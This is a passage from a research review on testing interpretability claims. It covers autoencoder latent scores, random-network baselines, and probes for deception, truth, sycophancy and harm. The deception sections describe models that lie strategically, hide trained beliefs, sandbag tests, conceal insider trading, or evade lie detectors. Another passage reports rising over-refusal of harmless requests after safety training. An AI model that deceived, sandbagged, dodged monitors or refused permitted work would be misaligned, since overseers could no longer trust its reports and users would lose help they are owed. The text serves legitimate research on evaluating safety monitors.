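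Recall is a bigger problem, because none of these choices tests it well. If a latent misses half the cases of its concept, those cases are among the silent passages, where the latent doesn't fire but the judge would predict that it does. But random passages rarely contain the concept. If one passage in 1,000 is about fraud and the latent fires on half of those, only about one silent passage in 2,000 is a missed case. A test with 50 silent passages has about a 2.5% chance of including one, so a latent with a recall of 0.5 will nearly always get a perfect score.

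Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked directly for missed cases. They define a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on texts similar to those that activate it. To estimate this, they gave a language model 15 activating examples for each latent, without a description, and asked for ten similar new texts. The sensitivity score is the share of the new texts on which the latent fires.

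They applied this to an autoencoder with about a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Some of the 82 probably scored low by chance, since each latent was tested on only ten texts. A latent that fires on 70% of similar texts would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time. It would almost never score 0.2 or less, so the 23 are stronger evidence of low sensitivity.

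The new texts might have been poor imitations. To check, Tian and colleagues showed people 62 texts that had failed to activate their latent, mixed with other texts. The raters judged 79% of these 62 indistinguishable from the activating examples, compared with 83% of real activating examples.

The figure of six percent of well-scored latents is probably an underestimate, because Tian and colleagues had already excluded the latents most likely to do badly. They started with 10,000 latents and kept 2,061, dropping those that fired too rarely and those that stopped firing when the examples were shortened. Sensitivity is also a limited form of recall, because the new texts resemble the old ones. If a "harmful requests" latent fires only on requests about weapons, its examples will all be about weapons, and so will the new texts. The latent could have a sensitivity of 1 and still miss every request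 about poison.

Wider autoencoders had lower average sensitivity across seven types of autoencoder. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of width from that of k, the number of latents allowed to fire at once. They trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and measured how often a latent that fired on a text also fired on a paraphrase. The table shows the results for the latents they call rare.

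| Setting varied | Values | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| k | 32, 64, 128 | 0.65, 0.59, 0.50 |
| Number of latents | 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.58, 0.59, 0.57 |

Here, raising k made rare latents less reliable, while width had little effect. This doesn't refute Tian and colleagues, whose largest autoencoders were about 80 times wider. Raising k also improved reconstruction, so anyone choosing an autoencoder for its low reconstruction error would have picked the one with the least reliable rare latents.

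Huang and colleagues trace the losses to the cut-off between the k latents that may fire and the rest. Among activations closest to the cut-off, 94% disappeared in the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. The decline may therefore come partly from counting very weak activations as firing. A higher threshold would remove many of these but lower recall somewhat. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the losses may be correct, since a latent for a particular word should stop firing when a paraphrase drops that word.

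Their "rare" latents still fire between 0.5% and 5% of the time, and the averages leave out anything rarer. In Gerasimov and colleagues' autoencoders, also trained on GPT-2, even the stable latents fired on only 0.44% of tokens on average. A latent for deception would probably be rarer still, so these results may not apply to it.

### Latents from a random network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the score depends on the model having learned anything. They trained TopK autoencoders on the activations of Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In one version, they replaced all the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. In another, they did the same but kept the original embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the model. A third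 version used Pythia's starting weights from before training.

They also needed a control that should fail, so they used the trained model but gave it a new random vector each time a token appeared, which meant that two occurrences of "cat" had unrelated vectors.

Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents per autoencoder with the fuzzing test, using AUROC. The random models scored much closer to the trained model than to the control. For the largest model, the paper also gives details of 16 randomly chosen latents per version, two from each of eight layers. The table shows the averages for these latents, which are too few for a gap of 0.02 to be meaningful.

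| Version of Pythia 6.9B | Interpretability score | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Random weights, original embeddings | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Random weights throughout | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| Control | 0.49 | 0.54 |

The last column is their measure of how abstract a latent is. They calculate the entropy of the latent's activation across different tokens in the passages where it fires most strongly, which is 0 if it fires on a single token. Entropy stays low in the random models, whose latents mostly respond to one token or a few, but in the trained model it rises from an average of 0.14 in the first four sampled layers to 0.52 in the last four.

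As the trained model's latents become less tied to single tokens, their scores fall. Their average score in the last four layers is 0.79, compared with 0.90 and 0.88 for the two random versions, so a researcher who chose between these systems by score would pick a random one.

Individual latents show why. The only perfect score among the 64 belongs to a latent in a random network that fires on the ampersand. A latent in the trained model fires on parts of the name Procter & Gamble, at least in all five examples given. This latent seems more interesting, but it scored 0.71 because its description is about short sequences of characters that look like fragments of words.

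Some high scores come from latents that mix unrelated words. One latent in a fully random network scored 0.92 with a description that lists "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog" and gives each word a separate meaning. In coreference this would be a merge. Here a judge can use the list of words to predict when the latent fires, so a high score is not evidence that a latent represents one thing.

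Entropy is an imperfect measure of abstractness. The control has the highest value in the table because its latents fire on tokens with no pattern. A fairly abstract latent could also have an entropy of 0, for example if it fired on "bank" only when the text was about money. Entropy is more useful alongside the interpretability score. Heap and colleagues plotted one against the other and found a difference that the average score doesn't show. Only the trained model had latents that were high on both, meaning that they fired on many different tokens for a reason the description captured.

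### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and made parts of the autoencoder random. They constrained the latents' reading and writing directions in three ways:

- Frozen writing directions stay at their random starting values.
- Soft-frozen writing directions may move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.
- Frozen reading directions stay random, so training can change only how strongly a latent must respond before it fires and what it writes.

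These scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Probing means predicting a concept, such as sentiment, from the single best latent. For causal editing, researchers swap latents to change one fact in the model's output about Paris, such as its country, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

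Each of these pairs uses the random variant that did best on that test. No single variant came close to full training on every test, as the results for one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B show.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen writing directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen writing directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
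| Frozen reading directions | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen variant scored nearly the same as full training on interpretability, but with frozen reading directions, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say in their summary that the baselines "match" trained autoencoders. Across three layers in two models, fully trained autoencoders did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. But the gaps are often small, and a high score is weak evidence that an autoencoder found the model's real features if a partly random one can get most of that score. Probing has the further weakness that, with 73,728 latents to choose from, some will fit a concept by chance. Klotz and colleagues used untrained autoencoders to correct for this.

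Some of the ties on causal editing are uninformative. The score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving the others alone, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. On a later layer of Gemma-2-2B, the trained autoencoders got 0.51 and the random variants got 0.49 to 0.51. One random variant on Llama-3-8B failed completely, explaining none of the variance and scoring 0.500 on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for full training. In these cases, editing barely worked for any autoencoder. The earlier Gemma layer in the table is better evidence because the trained autoencoder clearly succeeded there.

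The soft-frozen variant is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of its starting directions having a similarity of at least 0.8 with a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the constraint still allows a lot of learning. Training can also change the reading directions, which determine when a latent fires.

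A stricter version partly answers this objection. When the writing directions had to keep a similarity of at least 0.95 with their starting points, which limits their similarity with such a feature to 0.31, the causal editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64.

### A test with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the right number of latents and the right sparsity, then checked how many of the known directions it recovered.

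| Type of autoencoder | Recovered, all features equally common | Recovered, some features much rarer |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

In the last column, the more realistic case, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. Nearly all the features they recovered were among the most common. The formula that set the frequencies gives the most common 8% of features about 55% of all activity, so an autoencoder can reconstruct much of the data without learning the rest. Similarly, when a coreference score weights groups by size, a program can do well by getting the main characters right.

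TopK's success shows that the task was possible. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its strict limit on the number of active features for each input leaves fewer other ways to reconstruct the data. TopK also did best on a second artificial benchmark, in which features were correlated. On real activations, though, TopK autoencoders with frozen parts were again competitive with fully trained ones. That doesn't prove that TopK fails on real models, since the same tests had failed to distinguish good autoencoders from bad ones elsewhere. But its success on artificial data is weak evidence that it finds a real model's features, which may not be independent, randomly placed directions.

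### How much do the random baselines prove?

One reply to Heap and colleagues, which they also make themselves, is that random networks preserve structure from the text, so the latents found in them are real. Suppose an activation is x = Dz, where z lists the few things present in the input and D holds a direction for each. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions, but the same few things are present, and an autoencoder can still find them. Their control supports this argument, because scores drop to chance once a token no longer has a consistent vector. In toy experiments, they also found signs that random networks can make activations look sparser than the input.

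On this view, the ampersand latent's perfect score is accurate, since the latent does detect ampersands, but it doesn't show that the model learned to represent them. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that interpretability researchers, including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, accepted the results but thought the scoring procedure explained part of them. The commenter wasn't surprised that autoencoders might learn features of the data rather than of the model.

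Two systems can have the same score without having the same features, which limits how the random network's score can be used. Klotz and colleagues could subtract an untrained autoencoder's score because both autoencoders had to match the same labelled concepts. Chance-adjusted indices such as ARI also compare every output with the same labels. But automated interpretability tests each latent against its own description, so the test may be easier for one system than for the other. Subtracting 0.87 from 0.85 would suggest that training had added nothing, which the entropy results contradict. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score is not enough to show that an autoencoder has found complex, learned computations.

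Other tests do separate trained systems from random ones. Token entropy distinguished the trained Pythia model from the random versions in the later layers, and the fraction of variance explained separated fully trained autoencoders from partly random ones in every comparison. It also helps to check whether a latent is stable, meaning that it reappears in other training runs. In the trained GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable and unstable latents have different kinds of description. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% and 32% respectively. Stable latents don't always represent broad concepts, though, because some respond to a single word.

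The interpretability score can also detect real differences. *Sparse Transformer* compared two language models that predict text equally well, an ordinary one and one that limits how many neurons can fire. The sparse model's neurons scored 0.87 and the ordinary model's 0.61. This is good evidence that short descriptions fit the sparse model's neurons better, but it doesn't show how broad the neurons' concepts are.

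Even a real difference in interpretability scores may not matter for every purpose. Wang and colleagues trained 90 autoencoders on three language models and compared the autoencoders' interpretability scores with how well their latents steered the models' answers. Kendall's τ was 0.30, so the more interpretable of two autoencoders was also better at steering about 65% of the time. When they kept only the latents that most changed the model's next-token predictions, which someone would want to use for steering, the correlation fell to about zero.

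## How well do claims about deception, truth and other safety concepts hold up?

Safety teams would most like to detect deception, falsehood, sycophancy and harmful content. For these concepts, researchers usually train probes on labelled examples instead of finding latents first and naming them afterwards. This gives each probe a clear target, but the probe may detect nuisance attributes rather than the concept. For some of these concepts, the labels are also in doubt.

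### Deception

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a linear probe could detect strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how the probe is trained. Simple factual statements each appear twice as the model's own response, once after it is told to pretend to be an honest person and once after it is told to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. It ignores the last five tokens of each statement, so it can't simply learn whether the statement is true.

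Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probe on much more complicated situations, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives the AUROC as 0.96 to 0.999, which is a success for a probe trained only on simple facts.

Another of the original figures, a detection rate of at least 96% with 1% false alarms, has not held up. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce it only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The threshold should be the score that 1% of harmless responses exceed, where a response's score is the average over its tokens. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the responses and used the score that 1% of tokens exceed. Correcting this lowered the detection rate on role-playing scenarios from 96% to 73.2%. AUROC doesn't use a threshold, so the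 mistake doesn't affect it.

Natarajan and colleagues built the same kind of probe for Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten datasets, where its AUROC averaged 0.689. It scored 0.984 on lies the model was openly instructed to tell, but 0.374, which is worse than guessing, on lies that contradicted a known fact under pressure. It scored only 0.518 on deliberate underperformance, which was one of the original test situations, so the first result may depend on the model. Probes trained on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations did contain a usable difference, though some of that performance may come from nuisance attributes specific to each dataset.

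In one example from Natarajan and colleagues, the instructions told the model to act as a spokesperson for Boeing and protect the company's reputation, but the model gave a truthful answer about the 737 MAX. The probe flagged this answer as deceptive. They suspect that the probe responds when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for lying.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested what such probes respond to by having three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They paired each character's false answer with the true answer that the same model gave as an ordinary assistant. At first, each answer came after the instructions that had produced it, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the character's instructions. They then placed both answers after the character's instructions.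 In a separate test, only the false answer obeyed a formatting rule. For example, the model was told to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices were "(13)" and "[11]". The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Separate instructions | Same instructions | Only the false answer obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
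| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false statements | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| True and false statements, some against instructions | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on the formatting test. This shows that obedience is a nuisance attribute for these probes, and the deception probe depends on it heavily.

The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. They added yes-or-no questions to its training data, with instructions to give the wrong answer, so that truth and obedience conflicted, which is the same idea as Klein's use of conflicting cases. The perfect score on formatting is unsurprising, since they designed the training data to remove that weakness. The result for the characters is more impressive, because the training data contained no characters and the probe stayed above 0.90 on all three models. Other nuisances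 probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of the study's nuisance tests, but only 0.17 when both answers followed the same instructions.

Lies that a model has learned in training are harder to detect than lies it tells on request. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something, for example that they assume the user is a woman or that they deliberately fail maths questions in English. The hidden belief appears in the models' written reasoning, but their answers contradict it. The next table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly (0.5 is chance).

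| Detector | Lies on request | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier based on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

If 1% of honest answers set off a false alarm, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 means that the probe catches only 5% of lies. The threshold is part of the problem, since the first probe's AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. Training isn't the only cause either, because the first probe was again at chance when Cooney and colleagues instructed an ordinary model to hide the user's gender. The second probe, "Did you lie?", scored 0.85 on that test. The first probe therefore seems unsuited to this kind of lie, and training seems to have weakened the second. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had kept only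 examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

A probe can also work well across subjects but fail on other kinds of lie. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly detected lies about science and history. According to the paper, the probe may have learned the template used to produce the lies. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that detectors often fail on new types of lie, especially when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie.

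One response is to build a probe for each type of deception. Natarajan and colleagues wrote instructions for 16 types, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies. Choosing the best probe for each of the ten datasets raised average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, but they made that choice after seeing the results. A single probe chosen in advance reached 0.721. On artificial data for each type, the matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16 types, compared with about three expected by chance. But some of the types are hardly distinct, since scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and white lies, among others, correlated at 0.84 or more. "Deception" therefore seems to cover several distinct things, but fewer than 16.

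### Can anyone label deception reliably?

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently call strategic deception. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have learned a reflex, without aiming to mislead her. To tell the difference, researchers would have to vary the situation and see whether the behaviour adapts to what the other person believes.

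A model that says something false may also just be playing a role. One test in a widely used honesty benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well, but it also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as a short story would. Smith and colleagues doubt that it was trying to deceive anyone. Instructions may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. If the instructions did change its belief, Gemini was mistaken rather than lying when it said it was Qwen.

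Von Klinski's team avoids these doubts by counting any statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. They reason that a false statement can harm users whatever caused it. But Natarajan and colleagues say AI companies would prefer a detector that doesn't flag harmless role-play. Flagging the flat-earther is correct by the first standard and a false alarm by the second, so two teams could agree on every measurement and still reach opposite verdicts on the same probe.

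Some labels are probably wrong. Cooney and colleagues checked a dataset in which a model counts as lying if it gives a wrong answer to a dangerous question that it can otherwise answer correctly. An automated check disagreed with the official answer in 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. If all of those labels should be reversed, a perfect detector would have a balanced accuracy of (0.66 + 0.87)/2, or about 0.77, against the official labels. The automated check makes mistakes too, so the true effect is uncertain.

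The comparison with coreference only partly holds for deception. Annotators can settle many coreference disputes by rereading the text, but to label a statement a lie, they need to know what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues point out that finding this out is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies that another method has already exposed, and those may be easier to detect.

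### How much depends on the prompt?

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC (71.0% on Llama 3.3 70B), compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts and 2.7% for the layer. They conclude that the probes capture the intention to deceive, whatever the subject. But the result would look the same if each probe had largely learned the wording of its instructions.

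*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studies this problem for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers usually look for this by averaging the activations for prompts that announce a test and for prompts that resemble ordinary use, then subtracting one average from the other. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and combined them into 36 pairs, always with the same task text.

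Two directions based on different tasks but the same pair of prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions from different pairs. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between a model's score and the logarithm of its size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the prompts, and was positive for 21 pairs of prompts and negative for 15. Two published studies had conflicting results on whether larger models score higher, and Noël could reproduce either result by choosing different prompts.

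Only 0.8% of the variance in the scores came from consistent differences between the models. Much more came from different models responding differently to the same prompts. For k pairs of prompts and n blocks of test items, the reliability of a comparison between models is

reliability = M / (M + A/k + B/n + C/(kn))

where M is the variance from real differences between models, A is the variance from how each model responds to each prompt, B is the same for test items, and C is the remainder. With one pair of prompts, reliability was 0.018. Adding test items without limit would raise it only to 0.021, because A is 13 times as large as B. Adding prompts could raise it to 0.54. If models really differ as much as the published scores suggest, about nine pairs would be enough for a conventional standard of 0.80.

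Noël also looked for simpler explanations of the published scores. A classifier given only which words each test item contained reached an AUROC of 0.993 on the standard test set. When Noël scrambled the labels that give a direction its meaning, the resulting directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. This high chance baseline makes a nuisance attribute a likely explanation for much of the apparent awareness, but it doesn't rule out that models can tell when someone is testing them. An earlier correlation between score and model size across 15 models also fell only slightly, from 0.600 to 0.561, after the one correction Noël could apply to it.

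Most of Noël's figures come from four small models in one family. The main conclusions held in two other families, but the effect sizes differed. The figures can't be applied directly to deception probes, which researchers fit by a different method. But Natarajan and colleagues' 70.6% is consistent with them, so a deception probe based on one pair of instructions is poor evidence about which of two models is more deceptive.

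### Truth

Since 2023, several groups have reported that language models represent truth along a single direction, while others have found that such directions fail on new kinds of statement. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, think both are right. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B for five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the other four.

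The probes did little better than chance, at about 0.55, on two kinds of lying. In one, the model dropped its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the model had instructions to pretend to be dishonest. A probe trained on all the data did well everywhere, so Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on narrower data fails to find it.

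That conclusion depends on an unusual choice of labels. When the user has asked for dishonesty, Ying and colleagues count a true statement as the lie, because it violates what the user expects. The probe trained on all the data therefore learned something closer to honest dealing than to truth. Von Klinski and colleagues label such cases the opposite way. Each probe can match its own labels, but because those labels conflict, the two can't both be probes for "truth".

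*The Truth Was Never Gone* gives a clearer example of a nuisance. If the training data contains only cases where the model complies and answers truthfully, the probe can't distinguish a true answer from the answer the model is about to give. When the model deceived, probes trained this way had an AUROC near zero at the final layer, so they ranked the answers almost perfectly in reverse. Probes trained on a mixture of compliant and deceptive cases reached an AUROC of 1.000, which shows that the information about truth was still there. Training on the mixture worked even for a model that had learned through rewards to answer falsely in every trial of one kind.

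Ying and colleagues also found that truth has no single direction. They trained a probe on all the data, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process with new probes. The first five directions, all at right angles to each other, worked well on every kind of truth, and the first had accuracies from 0.85 to 1.00. After removing the shared directions, they found others that each worked on one kind of truth and were near chance on the rest. Like absorption, this only partly resembles a coreference split.

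The angle between two directions is a poor guide to whether they agree. Plain cosine similarity explained 56% of the variation in how well one probe did on another's data. Ying and colleagues' alternative explained 98%:

similarity = (aᵀΣb) / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the two directions and Σ is the covariance of the test activations. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe is nearly perfect there, a probe with similar scores has to do well too, so the 98% is less surprising than it looks. Still, it means that Noël's cosine of 0.37 would be weak evidence without the changes in the scores.

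Steering gave a different result from detection. In Llama 3.1 8B, the narrow directions on average raised the odds of a correct answer relative to a wrong one by about 5%, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%. These effects are small, but they suggest that the best direction for detecting falsehood may not be one the model uses when it answers.

### Sycophancy

Many studies treat sycophancy as one behaviour with one direction. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested this with arithmetic and simple factual questions that the model had been shown to answer correctly. They counted it as sycophantic agreement when the model repeated a user's wrong answer, such as 5 for 18 − 12, and as genuine agreement when it repeated the right answer, 6. They counted "You are brilliant" as praise, whichever answer followed.

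Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement in Qwen3-30B were almost identical in the early layers (cosine 0.99) but almost at right angles by layer 25 (cosine 0.07). The direction for praise stayed close to a right angle to both. In the middle layers, AUROC for separating the two kinds of agreement was above 0.97. Steering the model along each direction changed the intended behaviour a lot and the other two very little. Results were similar in two smaller models. Mueller and colleagues' latents failed this kind of test, so passing it is good evidence that a single sycophancy score merges separate behaviours.

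Sycophantic agreement differs from genuine agreement in that the answer is false, so the direction between them might partly represent falsehood, and a probe could rely on that. Falsehood is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because steering towards falsehood alone should also have made the model contradict users who were right, but genuine agreement barely changed.

The praise direction may cover less than its name suggests. Vennemeyer and colleagues added compliments about the user or the question, but *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found that most sycophantic praise exaggerates the quality of the user's work. A probe that detects "You are brilliant" might miss "This business plan has no weaknesses". The same paper cites a survey in which experts consistently recognised unwarranted praise as sycophantic but disagreed about many other behaviours, so there is no agreement on what a general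 sycophancy probe should detect.

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) divide sycophancy by motive into warmth, wish for approval, and fear of conflict. They gave Gemma 2 the same 948 situations under four conditions, one with a personality for each motive and one with neutral instructions. K-means separated the four conditions perfectly, with an ARI of 1.000, although the silhouette was only 0.365. However, each condition had its own instructions, so the clusters may reflect the wording rather than the motives.

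Jain and colleagues tried to rule this out by dropping the personalities and using the situation to create the pressure. Probes still distinguished the motives with 96.7% accuracy, but situations that threaten conflict are also worded differently from those that invite flattery. Probes transferred between the two set-ups with 81.7% accuracy after a correction, which is better evidence that they detect something beyond wording. However, all three motives share one dominant direction, and removing the directions found for each motive changed the model's behaviour by less than 7%. The case for three separate kinds of sycophancy is therefore weaker than the case for separating agreement from praise.

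### Harmfulness

A model could recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it, or refuse a harmless question about how to kill a process on a computer. Judging harm and refusing are therefore different, but common test data doesn't separate them. Noël's smaller check on refusal, for example, compares harmful instructions, which models usually refuse, with harmless ones, which they usually answer. A direction that separates the two sets could represent either harm or refusal. It could also represent neither, since the words alone separated the sets with an AUROC of 0.993, and length alone reached 0.799. To decide whether a model represents harm and refusal separately, researchers would need many cases in which it answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

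*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared several ways of making models safer. Training on pairs of better and worse answers greatly reduced harmful responses, but also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 20.5% to 27.7%. This is some behavioural evidence that models can become more willing to refuse without getting better at recognising harm, though the figures can't rule out a change in how the models judge harm.

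Probes did well at detecting harmful responses. Guan and colleagues tested four probes, which used the activations of Qwen2.5-32B, and two language models, which read the text. They set each threshold to give a 1% false-alarm rate on a separate set of responses.

| Detector | AUROC | Harmful responses caught | Actual false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over tokens | 0.982 | 89.6% | 3.9% |
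| Probe, last token | 0.972 | 73.7% | 2.5% |
| Probe, rolling average | 0.971 | 92.8% | 6.8% |
| Probe, attention | 0.965 | 85.5% | 3.9% |
| Text model trained for the task | 0.995 | 92.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 95.1% | 2.1% |

The text models were more accurate, but the probes needed far less compute because they reused activations that the model had already produced. A probe could screen everything and pass doubtful cases to a text model.

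Guan and colleagues also compared general safety data with data on cybercrime, physical harm or toxicity alone, but they used the data to steer a model's behaviour, not to detect harm. Steering along a probe's direction transferred poorly between these areas, and steering based on one area sometimes made general safety worse. The poor transfer is only weak evidence that the model represents each kind of harm along its own direction, because steering with probes had little effect on safety in any of their tests. Natarajan and colleagues' results for deception give some reason to expect a specialised probe to detect harm better in its own area than a general one, but this would need to be tested.

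### When the important cases are rare

A missed link in a coreference test lowers the score by a fraction of a point, but if a safety team misses the one occasion when a model conceals sabotage, the harm could be very large even if the team's detection method has a good average score.

An average hides a detector's poor performance on rare kinds of lies in the same way that a coreference score hides errors on small groups when it gives large groups most of the weight. Suppose a test has 950 lies told on request and 50 told to protect a hidden goal, and a detector catches 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second. It catches 860 of the 1,000 lies, or 86%. Giving the two kinds equal weight would lower the figure to 50%.

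Another weakness of AUROC is that it averages over all thresholds, including many that would produce far too many alarms. In Guan and colleagues' table, the last-token and rolling-average probes have practically the same AUROC, which gives no reason to prefer either. But when they ran the probes while the model was still writing, the last-token probe caught 62% of harmful responses and gave false alarms on 14.5% of safe ones, while the rolling-average probe caught 91% with 1.7% false alarms.

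AUROC also stays the same as harmful cases become rarer, even though the number of false alarms for each real case rises. In a million safe responses, the planned 1% false-alarm rate would produce 10,000 false alarms. The rolling-average probe's 6.8% rate on complete responses would produce 68,000, and reviewers reading that many could easily overlook the few harmful ones.

The missed cases may not be random, either. Smith and colleagues note that a model that deceives strategically might try to defeat the methods meant to catch it. Such a model could favour the kinds of lie that detectors miss, which would make its lies harder to detect than those in any test set.

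For these reasons, the evidence a probe needs depends on its use. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that lie detectors will be one useful tool among several in an audit, from a "strong hope", that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. A moderately accurate probe can fulfill the weak hope, and several of the probes above probably do. Probes are far from fulfilling the strong hope, partly because there are so few real examples to test them on. Even if a detector caught all of 20 genuine cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level.

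## How should a claim that a model represents a concept be tested?

The faults described so far have different causes, so no single test detects them all. A probe can have a near-perfect AUROC and still depend on a nuisance attribute, and a latent with no such dependence can still miss the rarest cases. In the eight-step procedure below, researchers settle the definitions before they see any results, and leave most of the tests that need a lot of work or compute until the claim has passed those that need little.

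1. Define the concept and its subtypes, and state what doesn't count.
2. Fix the matching rule and the thresholds before looking at the test data.
3. Report precision and recall separately for each subtype.
4. Score finding the instances apart from sorting them into subtypes.
5. Run the same procedure on useless outputs, random labels and untrained networks.
6. Name the likely nuisance attributes and edit them one at a time.
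7. Check that the model uses the representation.
8. Repeat with other seeds, prompts and datasets.

Most of these steps address faults that coreference researchers found in their own scores. The parallel is only suggestive for step 6, and step 7 has no counterpart in coreference.

### What counts as the concept

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is named after. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers try to measure traits they can't observe directly, but it applies equally to tests of language models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 such tests from leading conferences and found that 78% defined what they were measuring. Nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16% of the tests used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

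Porada applies construct validity to coreference and relies on two checks in particular. Convergent validity requires that two measures of the same thing agree, and discriminant validity requires that a measure not also track something else. Coreference tests have trouble with both, partly because the datasets define coreference differently. PreCo, a large dataset of texts from English exams, links two general mentions of "trees", which OntoNotes usually doesn't. PreCo also links "he" to "the teacher" in "he is the teacher", while OntoNotes doesn't.

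Porada trained the same program, LingMess, on each dataset and tested both versions on PreCo. The table gives F1 under B-cubed.

| Mentions in PreCo | Trained on OntoNotes | Trained on PreCo |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64.2 | 76.3 |
| General, such as "trees" | 12.0 | 70.5 |
| Joined by "is" | 0.8 | 63.7 |

The other rows suggest that much of the first version's loss on unfamiliar text comes from following a different definition. A reader who saw only the top row would conclude that this version copes fairly well with such text. Porada acknowledges that these results are correlations and don't prove the cause, but a score of 0.8 on a construction that OntoNotes annotators are told not to link is hard to explain otherwise.

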